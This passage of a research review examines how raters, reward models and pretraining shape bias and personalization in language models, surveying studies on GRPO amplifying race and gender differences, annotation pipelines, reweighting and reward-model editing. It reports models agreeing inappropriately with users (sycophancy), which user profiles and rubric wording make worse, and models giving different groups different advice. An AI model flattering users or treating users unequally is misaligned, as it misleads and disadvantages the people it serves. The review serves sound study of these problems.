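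The effect of the cue is the plain answer's margin over the full one for the beginner minus its margin for the expert, as in the earlier test for an interaction. If 65% of raters chose the plain answer for the beginner and 45% chose it for the expert, the Bradley-Terry formula would give margins of 0.62 and −0.20, so the effect would be 0.82. A reward model trained on the same raters' choices should show a similar effect. A much larger effect would mean that the reward model had exaggerated the raters' preference, and an effect absent from the ratings would have to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining. With 400 raters for each version, a difference of 10 percentage points would stand out from chance, but one of 3 points would not.

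A preference for the plain answer over the full one would concern only wording. To find out whether raters also reward lost content, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the plain and incomplete answers. Four results would be especially informative:

- If raters choose the plain answer more often for beginners but reject the incomplete one just as often for everyone, they are adapting the language without rewarding omissions.
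- If they choose the incomplete answer more often for beginners, the harmful part of the hypothesis is correct for this question.
- If raters reject the incomplete answer but the reward model favors it for beginners, the reward model has confused plainness with a lack of content.
- If the cue changes neither the raters' choices nor the reward model's margins, the explanation for differences in finished models lies elsewhere.

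Telling half of the raters about botulism beforehand would show whether raters chose the incomplete answer out of ignorance. Informed raters who still chose it for beginners would be making a different mistake, such as assuming that the user didn't want a warning. The experiment would need many questions on different subjects, since the danger of botulism may be unusually well known.

A difference in scores might come from the length or difficulty of the prompt instead of what it says about the user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured how several ways of signaling a user's identity changed the prompt. Stating the identity raised the prompt's estimated reading level by about 1.6 school grades, while adding an earlier conversation raised it by around 5. Researchers could check for this by adding a third version with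 an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "I've lived in this town for years". This control would have been useful in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, where Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell even with the educated users' biographies.

The closest existing test may be *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which measures whether reward models can adapt to a user's values and preferred style, including reading difficulty. But a reward model that perfectly follows stated preferences for easy reading could still wrongly favor simpler answers for a user who stated no such preference and only seemed like a beginner because of a misspelled word.

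As a rougher check, researchers could use existing preference data. They could estimate each user's expertise from the prompt in HelpSteer2 and test whether raters prefer answers with lower complexity scores more often when the user seems to know less. This would take little work, but beginners and experts ask different questions, so raters may prefer a simpler answer because the question is simple, regardless of who asked it.

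## From reward differences to different answers, and what the raters contribute

A reward model may score answers differently for different users, but this affects what they read only once a developer trains a policy on the scores. Demir and colleagues studied this training with pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of a person they mention, and found that it made the policy treat the groups less equally. It is harder to tell how much raters contributed, because the reward model also learned from AI labelers, written guidelines and its pretraining.

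### Training against a public reward model

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model. They trained it to imitate answers to 10,000 prompts from conversations that never refer to a person, so that this step would teach it as little as possible about treating people differently. The resulting model was even-handed but not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 updates to score higher on the Skywork reward model.

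The training prompts came in pairs, such as a request for savings advice from "a white person" and the same request from "a black person". Language models wrote the pairs and sorted them by whether race or gender should change the answer. The main experiment used only pairs for which the answer should not change.

The training method, GRPO, takes the scores of the 16 answers to each prompt, subtracts their average, and divides by their spread. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

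Suppose there are only four answers, with scores of 3, 4, 4 and 5. The adjusted scores are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If changing "woman" to "man" in the prompt raised all four scores by 0.24, the adjusted scores would stay the same. If the change raised only the second score, by 0.15, the adjusted scores would become −1.46, 0.16, −0.05 and 1.36. The policy would then learn to give the second answer more often when the prompt mentions a man.

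Skywork's scores contain both kinds of difference. To measure them, the researchers scored each answer twice, once under the prompt that produced it and once under the other prompt in the pair. They used only answers without words such as "she" or "black", which would have had to change with the prompt. The first two columns of figures show how much higher the same answer scored under the white or male prompt.

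| | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt | Average of the two | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.234 | 0.146 |

The average of the two reward differences is how much any answer gains from a white or male prompt. Half the difference between them is the extra reward an answer gets for being paired with its own prompt, which remains after training cancels the shared gain.

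Training can magnify this small bonus. An answer written for a man scores 0.379 points higher than one written for a woman under the male prompt, but only 0.088 points higher under the female prompt, a difference of 0.291. With β, the weight on the penalty, at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy would make the odds of giving the man's answer rather than the woman's about 18 times higher under the male prompt than under the female one. For race, the odds would be about 6 times higher. Real answers don't fall into two fixed types, so these figures only indicate that a bonus of this size could matter.

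The reason for the bonus is unclear. The program that checked for words such as "black" ignored names and would have missed a mention of African Americans. Skywork may have rewarded some answers for referring to the person's group and others for a difference in tone or advice.

### What training changed

Skywork's scores rose during training, including on prompts that mention nobody, and group differences grew at the same time. DiscrimEval compares a model's odds of answering yes for different people in decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The model trained with ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap on this test of any model in the study. It was also the least accurate on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer treats both groups alike.

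Three language models rated the open-ended answers on whether the advice, tone and assumed ability would stay the same if the race or gender changed, and on whether the answer commented on race or gender unprompted. Ordinary GRPO lowered all four ratings and left them below those of the other methods in the study.

A weakness of these ratings is that each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the other, so an answer that lectures a user about race would lose points even if every user got the same lecture.

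Demir and colleagues avoided this problem with a more direct comparison. They took the answers written for one group, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and scored them alongside the answers written for the other group, all under the same prompt. Before GRPO, the two sets scored almost the same. Afterward, Skywork gave higher scores to the answers written for the group in the prompt. The policy had therefore learned to write different answers for different groups, at least in ways that affect Skywork's scores.

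The DiscrimEval result may partly reflect a general rise in the model's confidence. The test measures gaps in log odds, which can widen when all of a model's probabilities move closer to 0 or 1. If the log odds of a yes for two groups rose from 2.0 and 1.8 to 4.0 and 3.6, the gap would double, but the difference in the probability of a yes would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.9. And on BBQ, the stereotype test that Elle also used, the model trained with ordinary GRPO did better than the starting model.

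The rating for assumed ability is the experiment's closest measure of simplification. In a second experiment, which added prompts where race or gender does matter and prompts that mention nobody, this rating stayed near the top of the scale with every training method. Race and gender may therefore affect a model's advice and comments more than how simply it explains things. Some prompts were also about a third person, such as a ten-year-old visiting Disneyland, so the results aren't only about how a model treats its users.

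Demir and colleagues tried four corrective objectives (Response Matching, Reward Symmetrization, Reward Expectation Matching and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching). They found that each slowed the growth of group differences but none prevented it. For example, a model trained with Response Matching told only the white user to claim an employer's matching contribution to a retirement account, and told only the Black user about savings programs at churches and nonprofits.

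Group differences still grew under Reward Symmetrization, which averages an answer's scores under both prompts so that the answer earns the same reward whichever group the prompt names. This suggests that the own-prompt bonus isn't the only cause. Training may have amplified small differences already in the starting model, or changed the model's behavior on questions unlike those it was trained on.

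### Post-training that reduced stereotypes

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers gave models real ChatGPT users' messages with a first name, then changed the name. GPT-4o compared the answers to a female and a male name without being told which was which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

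Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, which can mean education or engineering, and the model picks each meaning half the time for everyone. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this case.

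Researchers compared four finished models with earlier versions that had been trained on example answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They used 19 kinds of task, most of them chosen because they had shown bias. Stereotypes were less common in the finished models on every task. The best-fitting line put the finished models' rate at 0.21 times the earlier rate, and the paper's summary describes the biases as roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. One figure caption swaps the axes, which would imply an increase, but the text clearly describes a decrease.

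An early version of GPT-4o mini illustrates the change. When a user called Melissa asked "What is 44:4", it replied that this was a ratio of adults to infants. When the user was called Anthony, it brought up chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Some of the improvement may come from greater competence rather than from learning to be fair, because a model that can answer the question correctly is less likely to rely on associations with the user's name.

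The two studies may have reached different results for several reasons:

- **Starting point.** Demir and colleagues deliberately began with a model that treated groups alike, so there was more room for differences to grow than to shrink. OpenAI's models already showed stereotypes before reinforcement learning.
- **Cue.** A stored first name is a weaker signal than "I'm a black person". For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the name came with a message telling the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to follow that instruction. The other three models in the comparison received the name through ChatGPT's memory feature instead, so this message can't explain their results.
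- **Measure.** OpenAI counted only harmful stereotypes. Two answers can differ in advice or tone without GPT-4o seeing a stereotype in either.
- **Training.** Demir and colleagues trained on one public reward model, with no reward for fairness in the ordinary GRPO run. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that other measures taken after the example answers may have contributed to OpenAI's result.

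OpenAI's comparison of training stages also covered only gender, so it doesn't conflict with the findings on race.

The finished models still responded slightly differently to different names. GPT-4o judged GPT-4o mini's answer to the female name to be in simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. This could mean that GPT-4o mini simplifies its language slightly for women, but people's ratings of simplicity correlated only moderately with GPT-4o's (0.48). The researchers found no significant difference in the answers' overall quality. They didn't report whether the difference in language was larger or smaller before reinforcement learning.

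Together, the studies suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the rewards favor and how the model behaved beforehand. Neither study shows where the reward model's preferences came from.

### How people and AI labeled the Skywork data

Demir and colleagues used a reward model from a family that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) trained on 26 million pairs of answers. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models. People checked or labeled some of the data in the early stages, which covered at most about 1.1 million pairs, or roughly 4% of the number used for training.

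The human annotators also influenced pairs they didn't label. The researchers showed language models similar examples with human labels when the models labeled further pairs. They also trained a separate reward model only on pairs that people had verified, then used it to help decide which of the remaining millions of pairs to keep. A habit shared by a few annotators could therefore have spread through much of the data.

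But before annotators compared each pair of answers, a language model described the qualities users would want and wrote guidelines for judging the pair. Annotators had to base their verdict on these rather than simply choose what they liked, though they could correct them and consult search engines and chatbots. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this process may fail to capture minority preferences. If a guideline said that a beginner needed a simple explanation, a physicist and a school leaver might both choose the simpler answer, and the preference would have come from the language model.

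One of their experiments kept the annotators the same and changed what they had to work with. Reward models trained on the results differed in their average score on a set of benchmarks:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new annotations (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 |
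| The full procedure, including search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different batch of data. The batches alone could produce differences of up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the guidelines is uncertain. The 2.8-point difference between the simplest and the full procedure is much harder to attribute to the batches. Instructions and tools can thus change a reward model even when the raters stay the same. But the benchmarks measure general performance and don't show whether the reward model treated users differently.

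AI labelers are another possible source of the own-prompt bonus. Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of several language models to reduce the influence of any one of them. This helps with errors that differ between models, but an association they all share would remain in the combined labels. Labels from language models alone were also less reliable on subjective questions, agreeing with human judgments 63% of the time on subjective pairs and 75% on objective ones. Questions about tone or how much to explain are often subjective, and they are also where a cue about the user is most likely to affect the choice.

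Human judgment still added something that AI labels did not. In an early round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the benchmark score by only 0.1 points over the starting reward model, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. This is good evidence that human checking mattered for quality, but it doesn't show that different raters would have produced a different reward model.

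Liu and colleagues also tested whether personal information affected their reward models. They removed or replaced details in the prompts and answers, most of them indirect clues such as age or gender, and the models still picked the preferred answer more than 99% of the time. They concluded that the models ignore such information. Their test result is also compatible with the own-prompt bonus, because a shift of 0.15 will not change which answer wins if the better one leads by 2 points. But GRPO compares 16 answers by the same model, and a shift of 0.15 can easily change the order of those that are nearly tied.

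### The same ratings on different base models

If raters determined a reward model's preferences, the same ratings should produce the same preferences whichever language model the developer started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had a reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer, then looked at where two sets of words ranked, one about "agency" (such as success and ability) and one about "communion" (such as love and friendship).

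Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, a Gemma model's top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama model. One developer trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data, and the Gemma version still scored forms of "love" highest while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest.

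To rule out other differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start of training, narrowed during the first third, then stayed roughly constant. The raters can't have caused the remaining gap, because both models learned from the same choices.

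The narrowing is evidence that the ratings mattered too. The Gemma model came to score words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama model did the same for words such as "families". About 100,000 pairs from a larger dataset removed most of the difference, but the effect depends on the model and the training method. Reward models built on Qwen favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs didn't close their gap with the others. Another research group's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

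The Llama and Gemma models in the controlled experiment had already been through their companies' post-training, so earlier raters could have contributed to the values they started with. But the pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so at least part of that pattern came before any ratings.

These results describe default behavior, because none of the questions included information about the user. They are consistent with studies that varied the user or the dialect. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork reward models built on different language models deferred to users' mistakes at different rates, and Yang found that pretrained models already processed two dialects differently. None of these findings shows that pretraining created the own-prompt bonus.

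Pretraining may have contributed to the reward difference, because Demir and colleagues' policy and reward model both come from the Qwen3 family. If Qwen3's pretraining associates certain advice with men, the policy might write that advice slightly more often for men, and the reward model might score it higher when the prompt mentions a man. These shared associations would then produce a bonus even if no rater had considered gender.

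Scoring the same answers with one of the Llama versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which learned from the same 26 million pairs, would help show where the bonus comes from without new ratings or further training. If the bonus disappeared, the Qwen model would be the likely source. If it stayed the same, the preference data would become a more likely source, though Llama and Qwen may also have learned similar associations from similar web text.

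### An experiment that would isolate raters

To measure what raters contribute, researchers would have to change the rater pool and nothing else. Two pools would judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. The researchers would train a reward model on each pool's choices, starting from the same language model, and then train identical copies of a policy against the two reward models. Some prompts would come in versions that differ only in a cue about the user. Comparing the two policies' answers to these versions would show whether changing the pool shifts the default answer for everyone or changes how the answer depends on the cue.

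Any two groups of people will disagree somewhat, even if they have the same background. For comparison, the researchers therefore also need to split one pool at random and train a reward model on each half. If the reward models from graduates and non-graduates differ no more than those from two random halves of the graduates, education has made no detectable difference.

Repeating the experiment with a second base model would let us compare the effect of the raters with the effect of the base model. The invented results below show how much more often, in percentage points, a reward model favors the plain answer when the user seems to be a beginner rather than an expert.

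| | Graduate raters | Non-graduate raters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 20 | 12 |
| Base model B | 16 | 8 |

Here, changing the raters shifts the result by 8 points and changing the base model shifts it by 4. The smallest figure in the table is 8 points, and neither change has removed this remainder. It might come from the instructions, from something about the answers, or from habits that both groups of raters share. To find out, the researchers could add language models as a third pool of raters and repeat the ratings with instructions that don't mention complexity.

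The experiment would have to be large. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that with far fewer than 100,000 pairs, the base model's own preferences could hide some of what the raters taught. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human comparison, collecting 100,000 from each of two pools would cost at least $200,000. A smaller dataset might be enough if it covered only one kind of answer and one kind of cue, but the findings would apply only to those.

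The DICES project has part of this design. Every rater in one group judged the same 350 conversations, so researchers can compare how different pools of raters would have judged them. But 350 conversations are far too few to train a reward model, and the raters judged safety instead of choosing between answers.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the PRISM data came closer because it kept the prompts and answers and replaced only the human choices. But the new choices came from GPT-4o, which was far more consistent than people, and the experiment didn't vary any cue about the user.

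The new choices had little effect until the researchers supplied more varied answers. The full experiment could also wrongly suggest that raters don't matter if its answers are too similar. Its answers would therefore need to differ clearly in plainness while containing the same facts.

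## Changing the raters, the instructions or the reward model

Before training the policy, developers can try to correct these problems by recruiting or weighting raters differently, giving them different instructions, or changing how the reward model uses their ratings. The right choice depends on where the problem started. For example, new raters will do little to correct an association that the base model learned in pretraining.

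### Recruiting different raters

If a model's default favors some groups because its raters did, a developer can recruit raters in proportion to the population, as PRISM and Community Alignment tried to do. No published experiment seems to have trained one model on ratings from a representative pool and another on ratings from an ordinary pool while keeping everything else the same. The available evidence comes from comparing datasets that differ in several ways at once.

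Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for signs that raters reward agreement with the user. They had a language model grade answers on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The comparison covered Anthropic's data, Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from competing models.

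| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. The difference between datasets was larger when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. For those claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, but slightly lower than its loss rate in Community Alignment.

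Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools may better capture people's preferences against unwarranted agreement. They may be right, but the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and answers. A handful of American crowdworkers supplied most of Anthropic's data, yet its gap on the same invalid claims was only 3.4 points, so a pool can show little preference for unwarranted agreement without being representative.

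### Reweighting the raters a developer already has

Reweighting existing ratings costs less than recruiting more raters. The developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by a weight, so that ratings from an underrepresented group count for more. In the inflation example, only 20% of the raters resembled the novice asking the question, and the preference for the plain answer reversed once their share passed 60%. The next table shows the effect of giving those raters extra weight while keeping everyone else's weight at 1 and β at 0.1.

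| Weight on raters who resemble the user | Their share of the total weight | Weighted comparisons won by the plain answer | Plain answers from the optimal policy | Effective number of comparisons per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 99.98% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 33% | 63% | 99.6% | 900 |
| 4 | 50% | 55% | 88% | 640 |
| 6 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 500 |
| 9 | 69% | 45% | 14% | 398 |

Doubling the weight of these raters barely changes the answers. The detailed answer would win only if each of them counted more than six times as much as another rater. The last column is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, a standard measure of how much information weighted data contains. At a weight of 6, a thousand comparisons are only as informative as 500 equally weighted ones.

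In a pool of 40 raters, only eight would resemble the user. Weighting each of them six times as much as the others would give those eight people 60% of the influence and amplify any careless habits or unusual tastes they had. Reweighting also requires a record of who the raters were, and it can't represent a group with no raters in the pool.

Weighting the raters to match the general population may not be enough either. If half the population resembled the novice, the model would still give the plain answer 88% of the time. Ratings from people like the novice would serve the novice better, but an expert asking the same question would need different raters.

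Developers can also change how much weight different types of comparison get. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking the data by the validity and subject of users' claims, then balancing it so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. Simply giving more weight to comparisons involving invalid claims could backfire, because voters in Chatbot Arena tended to prefer the more agreeable answer to invalid moral claims. Extra weight on those comparisons would strengthen that preference.

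### Matching raters to users

A developer can instead send each comparison to raters who resemble the user. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, studied a similar idea with online comments, including some about African American and LGBTQ people. They concluded that raters who identify with the people a comment is about give more nuanced judgments of toxicity than randomly chosen raters. The study concerned offensive comments, so it doesn't show that matched raters would choose better chatbot answers.

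Matching raters to users seems most promising for dialect and tone, where other raters can only guess at the user's preferences. When beginners rate answers meant for beginners, they know which explanation they can follow, but they may miss more errors. Someone who has never canned beans, for example, is unlikely to notice that an answer leaves out the pressure canner. A beginner and a food-safety specialist could judge the same pair of answers, with the beginner choosing the clearer wording and the specialist checking the content. The instructions would then have to specify how to combine their judgments.

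### Rules that separate wording from content

NVIDIA's guidelines already ask raters to score complexity separately, but raters still have to notice missing content themselves. Under a stricter rule, an expert could list the facts an answer needs. Raters would reject any answer missing any of them, then choose the clearest of the rest. For the beans, the list would include the pressure canner and the temperature, so even raters who knew nothing about botulism could reject the incomplete answer, however easy it was to read.

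This would cost more than ordinary rating because an expert has to write a list for every prompt. Many open-ended questions also have no fixed set of necessary facts. A language model could do some of the checking, as one did in the *MIRA* study of medical questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader matched the agreed verdicts of five experts on 92.9% of 99 examples, though it checked for inappropriate agreement rather than missing facts.

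The wording of such a rubric can affect the trained policy. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether instructions to an AI judge could make a model more sycophantic. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The prompt for the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views".

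The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with GRPO, using the same prompts but a different rubric for each copy. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasized a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the rubric emphasizing the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it.

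This is unusually direct evidence that instructions can change a policy, because the researchers changed the rubric and kept the rest of training the same. But they deliberately chose values likely to produce the effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment also used AI judges and one small model, and human raters might ignore a rubric that told them to reward obvious mistakes.

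### Public input on a model's rules

The public can also influence the rules that raters and models follow. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. They also scored a set of prepared criteria and wrote their own.

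OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Average agreement of 80% can hide a group that disagrees much more often. If four in five participants agreed with the ranking 90% of the time and the rest agreed 40% of the time, the average would be 80%. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for later research. It also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from earlier human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

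OpenAI tried two methods of turning the rankings into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize the indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation. The automated method missed this. But reading everything by hand would be difficult with many more participants.

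OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Participants didn't review the final wording, and the study didn't measure whether the changes altered a trained model's answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in.

Public input of this kind mainly affects the default. It could produce a rule that beginners should get the same facts as experts, but it wouldn't ensure that raters apply the rule correctly or that the reward model learns it.

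### Keeping disagreement in the reward model

A standard reward model reduces disagreement to a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a range of possible scores instead, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model estimates an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer. The predicted chance that a rater chooses answer 1 over answer 2 is

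P(rater chooses answer 1) = Φ[ (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ]

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. During training, the model can widen the spread of an answer that divides raters.

The spreads can reveal that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer. It was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for its harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share revealed the mixture of instructions, even though the method used no record of which instruction each rater had followed.

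Developers can use the spread to score answers cautiously. The researchers replaced each answer's average score with a low score that the answer should exceed 99% of the time. On the combined data, the standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreaks. A second version of the new method did so for 32% using average scores, but for only 13% using cautious ones. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since estimating a distribution didn't help by itself. The second version's accuracy on ordinary questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

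Cautious scoring could sometimes protect a minority. In the college example, suppose leaving out the Pell Grant is worth +0.3 to wealthier students and −2 to poorer ones, while including it is worth −0.3 and +2. The low score is −2 for leaving it out and −0.3 for including it, so cautious scoring favors including it. But anonymous comparisons don't reliably show how strongly people feel, so the model might not learn these values. In other cases, cautious scoring could remove a useful answer because a few people strongly dislike it. The spread also doesn't show which users want which answer.

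In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead built a system that predicts how each rater in the dataset would judge a new item. A developer decides how many jury seats to give to people with particular characteristics. The system fills the seats at random from matching raters and averages their predicted verdicts. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the averages.

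In the inflation example, a jury of 12 would need eight members who resemble the novice for the plain answer to lose its majority. The plain answer would win about 51% of the predicted votes with seven such members and 47% with eight. The developer can change the jury without collecting new ratings or retraining the model, so it is easy to check how much the result depends on who is on the jury.

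Gordon and colleagues tested the system on toxic comments. According to VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias*, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries with almost three times as many nonwhite members as a large public dataset and about 32 times as many nonbinary members. Gordon and colleagues report that the moderators' juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. This figure doesn't measure whether the decisions improved, because the correct decision depends on whose judgment should count. The system needs enough ratings from each person to predict their views.

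### A reward for each group or person

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group, or give a single reward model information about the user. In the inflation example, a reward model trained only on ratings from people like the novice would score the plain answer 0.85 lower than the detailed one. The policy would then give novices the detailed answer, while other users' answers would stay the same.

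Group rewards can turn a modest average preference into a stereotype. If 60% of graduates prefer detailed answers, training could lead the model to give detailed answers to almost all graduates, as in the inflation example. A separate reward for each person avoids this, but individuals supply little data. If someone prefers plain answers 60% of the time, there is about a one-in-four chance that they would choose them in 10 or fewer of 20 comparisons, which would hide or reverse the preference.

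A cheaper approach is to describe the group in the prompt and hope that the reward model adjusts. Elle tried this with 180 demographic groups and three kinds of description:

- a short biography, such as "I was born as a female";
- an instruction to answer as a member of the group;
- a survey question about the trait, followed by the group's answer.

On opinion questions, most reward models matched the target group better without a description of that group. The descriptions had statistically detectable but very small effects on agreement (0.06 to 0.15 on the measure used). In the StereoSet test, the descriptions made two models more likely to favor stereotypes and one less likely, while two others changed little. Elle found no evidence that describing a group reliably steers a reward model away from its existing biases.

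These were mostly small models from 2023 that had learned to score a chatbot's answers, not to imitate survey respondents. A reward model trained with information about its users might respond better, but the result shows that developers can't assume a description will work.

Whether personal rewards are desirable is also disputed. People want different things, and a single reward would leave out many of these differences. In PRISM, even the most popular model would be an American participant's first choice less than half the time. But if a user likes being told they are right, a reward model trained on that user's choices may learn to reward flattery.

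Information about the user can already increase inappropriate agreement in finished models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each meant to get the model to agree, and tested 14 models with and without a paragraph about the user. The paragraph raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 21.4 for GPT-4o mini and 7 on average. A profile of a different person made little difference.

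The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. With 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of unrelated science and coding questions in between, inappropriate agreement was 2.4 points higher than with no added text. The researchers designed the messages to elicit agreement from each user's model, so the effect may be smaller in real conversations. They also added the profile to the prompt of an already trained model, so the experiment doesn't show how training with personal rewards would affect a model.

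*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that user memory profiles are associated with more agreement with users, but it argues that models can personalize without being sycophantic. In a political discussion, for instance, a model can recognize the user's views and still introduce others. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers have not clearly separated sycophancy from personalization. *OP-Bench* (2026) helps test this boundary by checking whether models accept factual errors, false memories and exaggerated value claims related to a user's profile.

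One compromise would let personal preferences affect tone and wording while holding accuracy and completeness to a common standard. Adding a score for personal preference to a score for the common standard might not be enough. If an answer lost 2 points for leaving out the pressure canner but gained 3 because the user liked short answers, it would score higher than a complete answer. Completeness would have to be a requirement that personal preferences couldn't override.

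Personal rewards also need data that some users may not want to share. Someone new to the service, or who keeps their history private, would get the default answer or one based on a guess about their group.

### Editing a trained reward model

Developers can also edit a finished reward model without collecting new ratings. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only its last step, which turns the model's internal list of numbers for an answer, h, into a score:

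score = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers first use natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites to find which internal patterns go with features such as length. They then calculate a direction C for each feature and reduce the weights along it:

new w = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

The number λ controls the strength of the edit, and the researchers limit it so that accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't fall too far. For each new dataset, BiasReducer selects the features that most affect the scores, without needing data on which answers people preferred.

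Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. The 18-point gain, from 33% to 51%, was on comparisons where style conflicted with people's preferences. The final accuracy was still about what guessing would achieve, so a large part of the problem remained.

The researchers also trained two small policies with an edited reward model. Their answers were less wordy and less sycophantic than those of policies trained with the original, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality as similar or better. Answers from the Qwen policy averaged 285 words instead of 331. Claude may not have noticed every missing fact when rating general quality, so the shorter answers may have been less complete.

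Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit the reward model's internal activity instead. They find neurons, the small units that make up the network, whose activity rises or falls with an unwanted feature. When the model scores an answer, they replace each of these neurons' activity with its median from a sample of 500 examples. They edited fewer than 2% of the neurons in the two reward models.

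Shinoda and colleagues' method had mixed results. On difficult comparisons where the better answer had a plainer style, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. A simple length penalty raised accuracy more on these comparisons, to 51.3% and 59.6%, but it did worse when the better answer was also the more elaborate one. The researchers caution that their method may not work for features they didn't study.

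Both methods target features of the answer. Shinoda and colleagues tested length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and how many words an answer shares with the prompt. BiasReducer targeted length, wordiness, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. Sycophancy depends on what the user has said, but none of these features is a cue about the user, such as dialect, education or apparent expertise. Reducing a reward for length could even favor the incomplete bean answer.

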